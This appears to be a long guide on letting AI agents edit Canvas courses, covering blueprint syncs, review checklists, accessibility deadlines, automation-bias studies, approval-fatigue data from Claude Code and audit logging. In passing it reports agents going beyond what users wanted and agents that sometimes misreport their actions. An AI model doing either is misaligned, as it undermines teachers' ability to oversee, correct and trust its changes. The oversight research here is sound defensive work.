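Canvas also has a Beta environment, a separate copy of the whole site where Instructure previews new features. Xavier University's *Canvas IgniteAI* tells faculty to use the Agent there. Students have no access to Beta, so they can't see mistakes made there. Beta resets every week, typically on Saturday, which permanently deletes whatever people made in it. Xavier recommends exporting the course by the end of Friday and later importing only the parts needed.

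This is a clever way to introduce an agent to a cautious faculty, though it suits short projects better than long ones. A teacher who spends three weeks rebuilding a course has to export and re-import her work every weekend, and could lose a week's work by forgetting once. Beta, like Canvas's test environment, may contain student records, so an agent working there could still have access to them.

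### Template courses

Some departments maintain one master course, which Canvas calls a blueprint course, and send its content to every section. A designer edits the blueprint and then starts a sync, which copies the changes to all the linked courses. If an agent puts a wrong answer in the blueprint's quiz and the department has 40 sections of 25 students, a single sync delivers the mistake to 1,000 students. None of their teachers approved it, and some may not know that anything changed.

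A correction doesn't always reach every section that received the mistake. The designer can lock items in a blueprint so that section teachers can't edit them, and a sync overwrites locked items in every section. If an item is unlocked and a teacher has changed it, Canvas keeps that section's version. For example, if a sync puts faulty text on an unlocked page and a teacher then adds her office hours to that page, the next sync won't correct her copy, and her students will keep reading the mistake.

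A person should therefore do the second review just before starting the sync, by reading Canvas's list of unsynced changes. The agent shouldn't be able to start the sync. A department that syncs often can also keep a second blueprint, linked to one empty course, for testing large changes.

Canvas also lets an administrator choose a template that it copies into each new course. A mistake in this template spreads more slowly, because it reaches only new courses. But correcting the template doesn't fix the courses already created from it, so someone has to find and correct those separately.

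### How good AI-made course material is

How carefully people need to review depends partly on how good the drafts are. *Instructional Agents* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents play roles such as teacher, instructional designer and teaching assistant. The system produced learning objectives, syllabi, slides, slide scripts and assessments for five university computing courses, including data mining and machine learning. The researchers generated each course at four levels of human involvement. Five experienced instructors per course then rated the material from 1 to 5 on how much revision it would need before use, with higher scores meaning less revision.

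The scores in the table are averages of the results for the five courses.

| Level | What the person does | Human time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Names the course | None | 3.01 |
| Catalog-guided | Supplies existing policies, course structures and student feedback at the start | 10–15 minutes | 3.52 |
| Feedback-guided | Comments on finished parts, which the system then redoes | 20–30 minutes | 3.45 |
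| Full co-pilot | Supplies the same information and responds after every step | 30–45 minutes | 3.74 |

More human involvement gave better material in all five courses. The autonomous versions averaged between 2.73 and 3.24, and the co-pilot versions between 3.55 and 3.98. Giving the system information at the start accounted for about 70% of the total improvement and took a third of the time. A teacher who spends ten minutes telling an agent about her policies and students may gain more than one who spends twice as long correcting drafts.

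Assessments, where mistakes lose students marks, were among the weakest parts. They scored as low as 2.31 without human help, and the co-pilot versions reached only 3.31 to 3.70.

The study has several limits. The instructors estimated how much revision the material needed, but nobody revised it, counted the factual errors or measured what students learned. The co-pilot versions also used about two-thirds more AI input and output than the autonomous ones, so the human contribution may not explain the whole difference. The main tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and current models would probably write better drafts. Forty-five minutes is enough to steer the slides and assessments for a whole course, but not to check them line by line.

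Yao and colleagues also had language models rate the material. The models gave nearly everything a score between 2.9 and 3.1, while the human scores varied much more. A school that used a model like these as its reviewer would have had trouble telling good material from bad. Newer models may judge better, but a school should test a model on material with known faults before relying on it.

Studies from 2026 are more encouraging about AI drafts, but the drafts still depend on review. In *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), a teacher replaced lectures with weekly closed-book tests and used AI to make learning sheets and answer keys. The sheets were usable across the whole course "only inside a review harness", and the answer keys were mostly correct. Mostly correct keys can still leave many errors for a reviewer to find. For example, if 95% of the answers were right across 12 tests of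 ten questions each, six would be wrong.

Students can't be relied on to catch errors in course materials. In the same course, 7 of 18 students said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when an AI explanation was wrong. The group was small and students may misjudge their own ability, but people learning a subject are usually badly placed to spot errors in it.

The system that Hernandez and colleagues built published 26 guides in five months and took about 1.5 hours of a person's time per week, or roughly an hour and a quarter per guide, including both approvals. Regular review can therefore be manageable, but the study measured how many people engaged with the guides, not whether the guides were accurate or taught anyone anything.

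*Verified, not generated* (2026) points out that earlier studies have not tested the effect of who reviews AI-generated material, or of whether students know about the review. It cites two experiments in which students learned about as much from AI-generated teaching videos as from human-made or recorded ones. But the researchers controlled what the videos said, and in classroom trials instructors usually review material before releasing it. The results therefore apply to AI material that somebody has checked.

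Rankings of models are no substitute for reviewing each change. In *StudentBench* (2026), expert tutors compared pairs of AI-written lesson plans for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. They answered five questions about the planning and three about the practice problems. Their answers show which model's plans tutors prefer, but the preferred plan in a pair can still contain a wrong answer.

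### What the reviewer checks

A reviewer with little time should begin with whatever affects grades. For a quiz, she should work out each answer before looking at the key, because it is easy to persuade herself that the key is right once she has read it. She should also check whether a second option could be correct, since students who chose it would be marked wrong.

The reviewer checks points and dates next, because they are quick to check and mistakes in them can have serious consequences. She adds up the points, confirms that the grading weights total 100% and compares every deadline with the term calendar. She should check both the text and the settings, because an agent may write "due Friday" in the instructions while the deadline in the LMS is set to Thursday.

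Factual checking takes longer. In *AI-Generated Slides* (2026), two researchers and the course instructor assessed slides that several AI tools had made from a web-programming textbook. Their criteria suit other subjects too. For accuracy, the reviewer compares the material with its source and checks the examples and the explanations of concepts. For teaching quality, she checks whether the material comes in manageable pieces, whether diagrams add something to the text, and whether it moves from concrete examples to abstract ideas without sudden jumps. In programming or mathematics, she should run the code or solve the problem, because an example can look correct and still fail.

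Material can be correct and still not belong in the course. If students are supposed to learn to interpret an experiment, five questions about definitions don't test that. The reviewer can write the relevant learning objective beside each question and see which questions and objectives have no match. An agent with read-only access can help. Xavier suggests asking Canvas's agent which learning outcomes aren't assessed by any assignment, quiz or discussion, although the teacher has to paste the outcomes into the prompt.

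Checking that a link opens isn't enough, because it may lead to the wrong edition or to a page with different content. Hernandez and colleagues had their agent replace any address it couldn't verify with a visible placeholder. This is a good rule for course pages because a placeholder is easier to notice than an invented reference.

Copyright is easy to overlook when the agent works from existing material. A teacher who asks for a page based on a textbook chapter may get sentences very close to the publisher's, or a redrawn version of a diagram from the book. She can compare the page with the chapter and search online for distinctive phrases. She also needs to know the source and licence of each image. Putting the material behind a login may help it qualify for some copyright exceptions, but a login alone doesn't make copying lawful.

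A quick look at a good-looking draft covers little of what a reviewer needs to check. In a customer story from Instructure, Brandon Mitchell of Hinds Community College asked the Agent to build a module from a single web page and found the result good enough to use without edits. He may well have been right, but the story doesn't describe how he checked the module's quiz, and the vendor chose the example.

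### Accessibility and the current US deadline

Students with disabilities may not be able to use a page that looks fine to everyone else. A reviewer should check that headings follow a logical order, images have useful descriptions, videos have captions, text stands out from its background, and every control works from a keyboard. These are among the requirements of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard.

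In the United States, a 2024 rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act makes WCAG 2.1 at level AA compulsory for state and local government bodies, including public schools and universities. Campus Technology's *DOJ Extends Deadline for ADA Title II Compliance* (2026) confirms that the rule covers content in an LMS. The first deadline was originally 24 April 2026, but four days before it the government postponed it. Under the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), the current deadlines are:

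- 26 April 2027 for public bodies with a population of 50,000 or more
- 26 April 2028 for smaller ones and for special district governments

"Population" means the number of people living in the area the body serves, not its enrolment. A small state university normally uses the population of its state, so the earlier date applies to it.

The extension took effect immediately as an interim final rule while the department collected comments, so the dates could change again. *Most States Progress on Website Accessibility, But Gaps Remain* (Farmington Voice, 2026) reports that the National Federation of the Blind has sued over the delay. In November 2026, Sims still treated the extended deadline as the one to prepare for (*Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, 2026). In the meantime, public institutions still have the Act's general duty not to discriminate.

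Agents can help with this work. Mitchell's college was changing font sizes across many pages, a task that Instructure says now takes "a prompt and a review". In March 2026, Canvas also added AI-written image descriptions to its course accessibility checker, according to Instructure's *Canvas release notes 2026-03-21* (2026). A person still has to compare each description with the purpose of the image. For example, "A line graph with two curves" is accurate, but it doesn't help a blind student who has to say where the curves cross.

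Scientific material is harder to make accessible. The Justice Department reports that a congressman wrote to it arguing that current technology, including generative AI, can't do this reliably at scale without human oversight. This is one politician's view, not a test result, but it is plausible because a misread symbol can change the meaning of an equation.

Agents can also introduce new barriers. Mitchell doesn't write HTML or CSS, but the Agent built him tabs, accordions, and cards that open when the mouse hovers over them. Someone who navigates by keyboard may not be able to open a hover card. A teacher who can't read the code can still test it by trying to reach everything with the Tab key.

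### A new late-work policy on 12 pages

Suppose a history teacher wants to reduce her late penalty from 10% to 5% a day for work due on or after Monday 2 November 2026. On the Friday before, she uses an agent to change the rule everywhere in the course. She first asks it to list every page that mentions late work, without changing anything, and to include the exact wording and whether each page is published. The agent finds 12 pages, nine of them published.

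| Page | Published | Current wording | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 assignment pages | 5 of 8 | "Late work loses 10% of the marks for each day." | Replace as one batch |
| Syllabus | Yes | The same rule, with an exception for a doctor's note | Change separately and keep the exception |
| Common questions | Yes | "A 100-mark essay handed in two days late gets at most 80." | Change separately; the new maximum is 90 |
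| Peer-review guide | Yes | "Late reviews lose 10% a day." | Ask whether the new rule covers reviews |
| Final project | Yes | "I can't accept late projects." | Leave alone |

A search for "10%" would have missed the common questions page, where the rule is hidden in an example. A literal reading of "everywhere" could have given the final project a late period the teacher never intended. She decides that the new penalty should also apply to peer reviews, so 11 pages need to change.

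The agent then writes the exact replacement: "Late work loses 5% of the marks for each day (10% for work due before 2 November)." It asks for a single approval for the eight assignment pages. The request lists their titles with links, shows the old and new sentences, and includes a software comparison confirming that nothing else on the pages will change. Five of these pages are live, so the new sentence will reach students as soon as the agent saves it. The teacher accepts this because she has read the sentence and it is the same on every page.

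The syllabus, the common questions and the peer-review guide need more rewriting. The agent puts each new version in an unpublished duplicate and requests approval for each one separately. While the teacher is reading, a colleague corrects an office number on one of the assignment pages. The software checks each page again before saving and leaves this one out of the batch because it has changed. The agent then prepares a new request that includes the corrected number.

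For the second review, the teacher opens the three duplicates. The new syllabus is missing the words "with a doctor's note", so she puts them back before pasting the text into the live page. She works out the essay example herself and follows the links on all three pages. Then she goes through the course in Student View and searches for the old sentence. The three unpublished assignment pages already have the new rule, but she will review the rest of their content when she publishes them.

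The old penalty is still in two other places, a PDF copy of the syllabus and Canvas's gradebook. According to Instructure's January list of limits, its Agent can't process uploaded files, so an agent like that wouldn't have found the rule in the PDF. The gradebook can deduct late penalties automatically. If its setting stays at 10%, a 100-mark essay that is two days late will lose 20 marks instead of the 10 stated on every page. Canvas applies one rate to the whole course, so before changing it the teacher also has to check what will happen to late work from October.

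She leaves the announcement until the pages, the PDF and the gradebook match. The agent drafts it, and she checks the wording, the date and the list of sections before approving it separately from the other changes. If the announcement went out first, students who opened the syllabus to confirm it would find the old rule.

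## How well people catch an agent's mistakes

In the late-work example, the teacher noticed that the agent's new syllabus was missing the words "with a doctor's note". Approval and review protect students only if people usually notice mistakes like this. Experiments suggest that they often don't, especially when the machine is normally right or asks for approval frequently. Most of these experiments tested doctors or programmers, so while they are useful for understanding how checking fails, they are a poor guide to how often it fails in a course.

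### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and it comes from trust. If an agent has set 50 deadlines correctly, the teacher has good reason to expect the next one to be right, so she checks it less closely. This can happen even if she reviews only one change a week.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among people who use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. They click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A teacher who distrusts the agent can still do this, because by the thirtieth request clicking has become a habit.

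Trusting the agent too much and having too many requests to review are problems that need different remedies. Telling a teacher how often the agent is wrong may correct her trust in it, but she will still have 30 requests to get through. Cutting those to three gives her more time for each, though she may still assume that all three are fine.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from suggestions they understood to come from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. Approval screens usually make rejecting a change more work than accepting it, because accepting takes one click, while rejecting means explaining the problem to the agent or doing the job by hand.

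### Early findings in aviation and radiology

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to human factors research in aviation. Researchers in this field distinguish errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. A teacher makes an error of omission if she doesn't notice that the agent skipped Section B. She makes an error of commission if she approves a deadline that falls in the holiday while the term calendar is open beside her.

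The review's clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image had a suggested rating beside it, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
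|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than people would tolerate in a real product. Rarer errors could be even harder to catch, because people would have less reason to look for them.

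Wrong advice can also make people less accurate than they would be with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations reduced accuracy below its starting level. According to the review, people defer more when an output is hard to check independently. Explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer, so an agent's fluent account of why it moved a deadline gives a teacher little reason to trust the change.

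*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the bias was much weaker or didn't appear. This is encouraging for a teacher checking her own course, although Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias even though they were experts doing a familiar task.

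### Doctors with flawed advice from ChatGPT

A trial from the summer of 2025 more closely resembles reviewing an agent's work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

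Physicians given the original advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the flawed advice in the other three cases didn't affect scores on these, the gap in reasoning scores on the other three was about 23 percentage points.

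Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Those who relied on the bad advice had therefore chosen to read it.

The trial was small and used fictitious cases. Every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Because everyone had taken the training, it also can't show whether training helped, only that 20 hours of it didn't solve the problem.

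### What is known about teachers

*When Should Teachers Control AI Generation for Mathematics Visuals?* (2026) compared ways for teachers to control AI-generated pictures for maths lessons, where the number of objects has to be right. The number was correct in 70 of 117 images (59.8%) when teachers steered the AI during generation, and in 91 of 93 (97.8%) when they had control afterwards.

Those are good results for control over a finished product, but they don't show that teachers catch 98% of errors. The researchers counted correct images, not mistakes that teachers found, and control after generation involved less automation. Counting apples in a picture is also about the easiest kind of check, because the teacher knows the right answer and can see all the evidence at once, which isn't true of a rebuilt module.

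Teachers who use AI for grading report that they still check its work. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), an engineering teacher compares the tool to a new teaching assistant and says they still review its work and make the final decision. This doesn't show how many mistakes the review catches. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment also made the final decision, and they still missed some of the AI's mistakes.

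*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a semester-long randomised experiment with 11 teaching assistants at a university. After grading homework, some received an AI draft of the feedback, which they could send as it was, edit or ignore. The experiment mainly tested whether drafts would lead teaching assistants to give more feedback. The researchers also measured how closely the final text matched the draft, but a close match is hard to interpret because the teaching assistant may have read a good draft carefully and agreed with it, or may have sent a bad one without reading it.

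The medical results probably apply to teachers in direction but not in size. A teacher often knows her course better than a doctor knows a fictitious patient, and she can look up a date or solve a quiz question. But she has less time set aside for checking, and the mistakes may lie outside her expertise. A historian can spot a wrong date for a treaty but may not know how Canvas stores extensions. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), a review of automation research for engineering education, concludes that novices tend to trust automation too much and experts tend to trust it too little. A temporary lecturer who took over the course last week is closer to a novice, whatever her degree.

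### How often people approve an agent's requests

The best published figures on approval come from programming. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. When the agent presents a whole plan instead, users reject it 39% of the time.

Approving 97% of an agent's requests is correct if those requests are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people were reading the permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

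The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but ordinary tiredness or a wish to finish could also have caused it.

Anthropic's own automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison favours the company's product, since it was announcing that this check would replace most prompts by default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, a weakness that the 2025 survey found in many studies of automation bias. A programming command is also harder to read than a line of course material such as "Essay 2, due 18 November". The 13.6% shouldn't be used as an estimate for teachers, but it is a strong reason not to assume that a person who approved a change also checked it.

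According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

The automatic check could soon affect teachers who have never written a program. In October 2026, Anthropic said that the check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A teacher who connects one of these apps to Canvas may find that software now approves changes she expected to see first. An institution that relies on her approval should review this setting now and after updates.

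### What happened when output doubled

Agents also change how much there is to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it.

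The company reached the goal after ten months. Active developers went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the typical request got longer. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

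He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed with less human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. These are rough measures that can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also a favourable case, with unlimited AI tools and many new projects.

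*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may be due more to who uses AI heavily than to the AI-written code itself. The review rate fell below 30% for people running fleets of agents.

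*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review. Somebody may have read them without leaving a comment, and anyone studying approvals in an LMS would also have trouble detecting unrecorded reviews.

An agent's mistakes are probably easier to miss in course materials than in software. A programming team has automated tests that fail when something breaks, and a colleague who didn't write the change can review it. A teacher who uses an agent is often the only person who checks the work, and is also the person who requested it.

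### A simple model of what gets through

The number of mistakes that reach students depends on three things:

errors reaching students = number of changes × share that are wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose an agent makes 120 changes, 3% are wrong and the teacher catches 60% of the errors. On average, 3.6 changes are wrong and the teacher misses about 1.4 of them. At two minutes per change, the review takes four hours. These inputs are illustrative, as are most of those in the table, because good figures for course changes aren't available.

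| Situation | Changes | Share wrong | Share caught | Errors reaching students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 120 | 3% | 60% | 1.4 |
| A more accurate agent | 120 | 1.5% | 60% | 0.7 |
| A more careful reviewer | 120 | 3% | 80% | 0.7 |
| Twice the work, checked less carefully | 240 | 3% | 40% | 4.3 |
| The detection rate of Anthropic's testers | 120 | 3% | 13.6% | 3.1 |

In the fourth row, students see three times as many errors even though the agent is no worse than before. The agent makes more mistakes because it does more work, and the teacher becomes less likely to catch each one.

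The model gives all errors equal weight, but a lost disability extension does far more harm than a misspelt heading. It makes sense to spend more of the four hours checking for the more harmful errors.

Checking a random 20 of the 120 changes would take only 40 minutes. If each change has a 3% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97^20, or about 54%, so the sample has about a 46% chance of containing at least one error. If the teacher catches 60% of the errors she looks at, her chance of finding at least one is about 30%.

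A sample with no errors is only weak evidence that an agent's other changes are correct. Even if 10% of the changes were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no errors about one time in eight. Sampling is much better at finding a mistake that the agent has repeated. If the agent used the wrong time zone for a quarter of the deadlines, a random sample of 20 deadlines would include at least one error more than 99% of the time. A teacher who finds even one error in the sample can then check every change.

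### Remedies for weak review

Some evidence supports asking for fewer, more important approvals. Anthropic's users reject plans far more often than single actions, and its testers did worse as they saw more prompts. People may reject a plan because they have changed their minds rather than found a mistake, so the 39% rejection rate for plans isn't a detection rate, but it does suggest that people read them. An agent editing a course could work in a sandbox without interrupting and ask for approval only for changes that students will see.

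Highlighting changes between the old and new text should help people notice missing material. *For the record*, a review of AI-written notes in healthcare, notes that omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what isn't there. A software comparison would show the missing doctor's note as a deletion, but it can't reveal something missing from both versions, such as a deadline the agent forgot to create. The expected benefit of highlighting is a sensible inference from how people miss errors, and a school could easily test it by giving two groups of teachers the same faulty page, with the changes marked for only one group.

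The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a way of directing people's attention. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 advice that contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each case. Each case score was the average of ratings from three other language models. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

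The physicians got both cues together, so it isn't clear which one helped. A similar display in an LMS could mark a quiz answer red when other models give a different answer. But a green mark on a wrong answer might discourage the teacher from checking it at all. The course in *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* used a related approach to marking, in which the AI flagged doubtful marks for a person to review. That saves time, but it misses mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

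Ordinary software checks dates and links better than a person does. A program can confirm that every deadline falls within term, that no quiz closes before it is due, that each extension is still later than the class deadline and that every link opens. It is as accurate on the last item as on the first, and it leaves the teacher more time for what a program can't judge.

An AI reviewer can handle questions of meaning that a program with fixed rules can't, but it also makes mistakes. When Anthropic tested its automatic check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the missed cases, it recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. The company says the check doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026),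 a study of software developers, also found no support for the idea that using AI for review solves the problem of having too much to review. It reports that 89% of respondents checked whether AI comments on the code they were reviewing were valid, which adds to their work.

A second reader makes the most sense for exams, which have few items and serious consequences. If two readers each catch 60% of the errors independently, together they catch 84%. In the model, that would cut the errors getting through from 1.4 to about 0.6. But a second reader who can see that a colleague has already approved the exam may trust the colleague just as people trust a machine, and then the two checks are no longer independent. The second reader should therefore finish checking before seeing the first reader's comments.

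Planted test errors can show how well reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. Airport security uses the same method when it inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. A department could put ten mistakes into a sandbox copy of a module, tell staff that such tests happen, and count how many the reviewer finds. It should keep the copy separate from live courses so that the mistakes don't reach students. Ten errors give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer finds six, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%, so the department should combine several tests before drawing conclusions and shouldn't use a single test to judge an individual.

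Training is worth having but is a weak safeguard alone, given how the physicians did after their 20 hours. The content of the training may matter more than its length. Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, recommends that software students repeatedly work with AI output that is correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or right for the wrong reason, and that they have independent ways to check it. The exercise would suit teachers too. People's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a workshop made up only of impressive demonstrations could do harm.

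### Does a human check only shift the blame?

Human review can miss mistakes, but a more serious objection is that it can shift the blame for them onto the reviewer. Suppose a university gives an agent wide access to its courses and justifies this by saying that a teacher approves every change. The agent sends her 120 requests on a busy afternoon, and she accepts them in ten minutes. When a deadline turns out to be wrong, the log shows that she approved it. The mistake now looks like hers, which protects the university and the vendor but not the students. The review may even have made things worse, because the university might have given the agent less access if it couldn't promise human approval.

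*The Human in the Loop* (Sturgill, 2026) quotes an Anthropic policy that requires a qualified professional to review AI output in certain high-risk uses and makes the customer responsible for its accuracy. In education, the policy covers standardised tests, certification exams and accreditation. Sturgill reports that scholars also recommend human review for feedback, grading and teaching materials. They have good reasons, such as the risk of cultural misunderstandings and the need to explain grades to students, but recommending review doesn't show that reviewers will catch mistakes.

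Human review can catch many mistakes, but it is only for show when nobody could realistically carry out the checks. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note, which is longer than people normally have when they approve something with a button. The maths teachers also produced nearly perfect pictures when they controlled the finished image and knew exactly what to count.

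A check in a course has a fair chance of working under similar conditions. The teacher needs one definite thing to look for, something to compare it with, and enough time to read the change before students see it. She also needs to be able to reject the change without losing a day's work. She can check whether seven deadlines match the term calendar and whether three extensions still apply, but she can't properly judge a single request to approve 120 changes. If a university can't break that request into questions she can answer, it should reduce what the agent is allowed to do instead of asking her to approve them all.

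## Recording changes, undoing them and responding to errors

Review won't catch every mistake an agent makes, so a teacher who uses agents regularly will eventually find one in a live course. To fix it, she needs to know what the agent changed, what was there before and what students have already done because of it.

### What to record

Suppose an agent moves the deadline for an essay. A useful record of that job would contain the following.

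| Part | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Give Section A until Friday for Essay 2" | Shows whether the agent misread the request or the teacher mistyped it |
| Data read | The assignment, its dates and three students' extensions | Shows which student records reached the model |
| Write | Essay 2, Section A: due 18 November → due 20 November | Identifies the item and gives the value to restore |
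| Approval | The teacher's account and the exact text she approved | Shows what she agreed to |
| Time and result | 12 November, 2:14 pm; Canvas accepted the change | Puts changes in order and reveals jobs that stopped halfway |

The old value is the easiest part of a change record to lose, because the agent's software has to fetch and save it before sending the new one. The *Audit Log* documentation for canvas-cli, a small independent Canvas tool, describes a log of every change with the time, the command, the item and Canvas's response. The log also contains a hash of the request, which can help confirm what the program sent but can't be used to restore a deadline.

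Ordinary software should write the record, since agents sometimes misreport what they did, and store it where the agent can't edit it. Products outside education already have logs like this. Microsoft's *Audit agent actions* describes one that includes tool calls, model calls and approval decisions. GitLab's *Audit AI events* describes a feature, still in beta, that produces one record per agent session. One record per session would suit a course, because a teacher who finds a wrong date could see everything the agent did in that session.

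### Whose name is in the log

When an agent works through a teacher's login or personal token, the LMS records its changes as hers, so no one can tell from the log whether she or the agent shortened a deadline. Others might blame her for a change she never saw, or she might blame the agent for a change she made herself.

Students also have difficulty telling the Agent's work from the teacher's. In Instructure's demonstration of the IgniteAI Agent, the Agent's message reaches each student as a message from the teacher. The Agent also doesn't label the material it writes, so some institutions add a standard footer or tell the Agent to include a note about AI authorship.

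An institution can make an agent easier to identify in three ways, each with a gap.

| Method | What it adds | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account | The agent's own name beside each change | Which person gave the instruction, if several share the account |
| A named developer key | The program's name or number beside the teacher's | Whether the teacher saw and approved the change |
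| A User-Agent header | A label that the program sends with each request | Whether the label is accurate |

The developer key is useful even if the agent acts through the teacher's account. Instructure tells administrators that when someone uses a token from a developer key, the app's name appears in that person's page views, where Canvas lists the pages and requests from each account. Instructure's *Canvas Event Metadata* includes a sample event that records the key's number, the user, the type of request and the internet address it came from.

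Instructure (2025) announced that from 1 January 2026 the live version of Canvas would reject any request without the header, partly to improve audit trails. This stops scripts that send no header, but a program can put any text in it. A browser agent may send the same header as the teacher's ordinary browser, so the rule does little to distinguish the agent's requests from the teacher's.

The log is clearest when the agent has its own account. Notion's *Audit log*, for example, describes a log that names an admin bot as the one that acted. A log needs a second name to show who was behind the bot. According to Instructure's *canvas_logs*, Canvas already stores two names when one user masquerades as another, with separate columns for the account and the real user. Agent logs could name the agent and the teacher in the same way.

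### Gaps in Canvas's own logs

Canvas's course log keeps old and new values, but the examples in Instructure's *Course Audit Log* are settings for a whole course, such as its name and start date, so a teacher may not find an essay's old deadline there. She would also need an administrator's help to look, and her department's administrator may not have access. Instructure's *How do I view course activity for an account?* explains that administrators of sub-accounts, which often correspond to departments, can't see the log. The log covers up to one year.

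Other records are harder to get after a month. Instructure shows only the last 30 days of page views by default, though administrators can download older ones. The web server logs are available through Canvas's data service for only 30 days. If a student might appeal in December about a deadline that changed in October, someone should save the relevant entries in October.

These logs need protection too. The web address in Instructure's sample event includes an access token, and anyone who read a real entry like that could use the token until it expired.

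### What the IgniteAI Agent keeps

The record users can see is their list of past conversations. Instructure's *How do I view my conversation history in IgniteAI Agent?* explains that users can also delete conversations. In the demonstration, a product manager said the retention period was two years "at the moment" and that the company was still discussing it.

This is a weak audit log, because the person whose changes are in question can delete it. The guide doesn't specify whether administrators can read conversations, whether deleting one also removes Instructure's copy, or whether a conversation shows the old value of everything the Agent changed.

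An institution can start with the label that Instructure publishes for each AI feature. According to Instructure's *AI Nutrition Facts*, the label covers how long the company keeps data and whether the feature has logging tools. The institution should then test the Agent in a course with no students. A teacher asks it to change one date, and an administrator checks whether any Canvas log distinguishes that change from one the teacher made by hand.

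### Restoring each kind of item

Canvas has no single button that reverses an agent's job, so the way back depends on the item.

| What went wrong | Way back | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rewrote a page | Restore an earlier version from the page history | The history doesn't store changes to HTML and CSS code snippets |
| The agent deleted a page, assignment or module | Add "/undelete" to the course's web address and choose the item | The list shows up to 25 items of each type |
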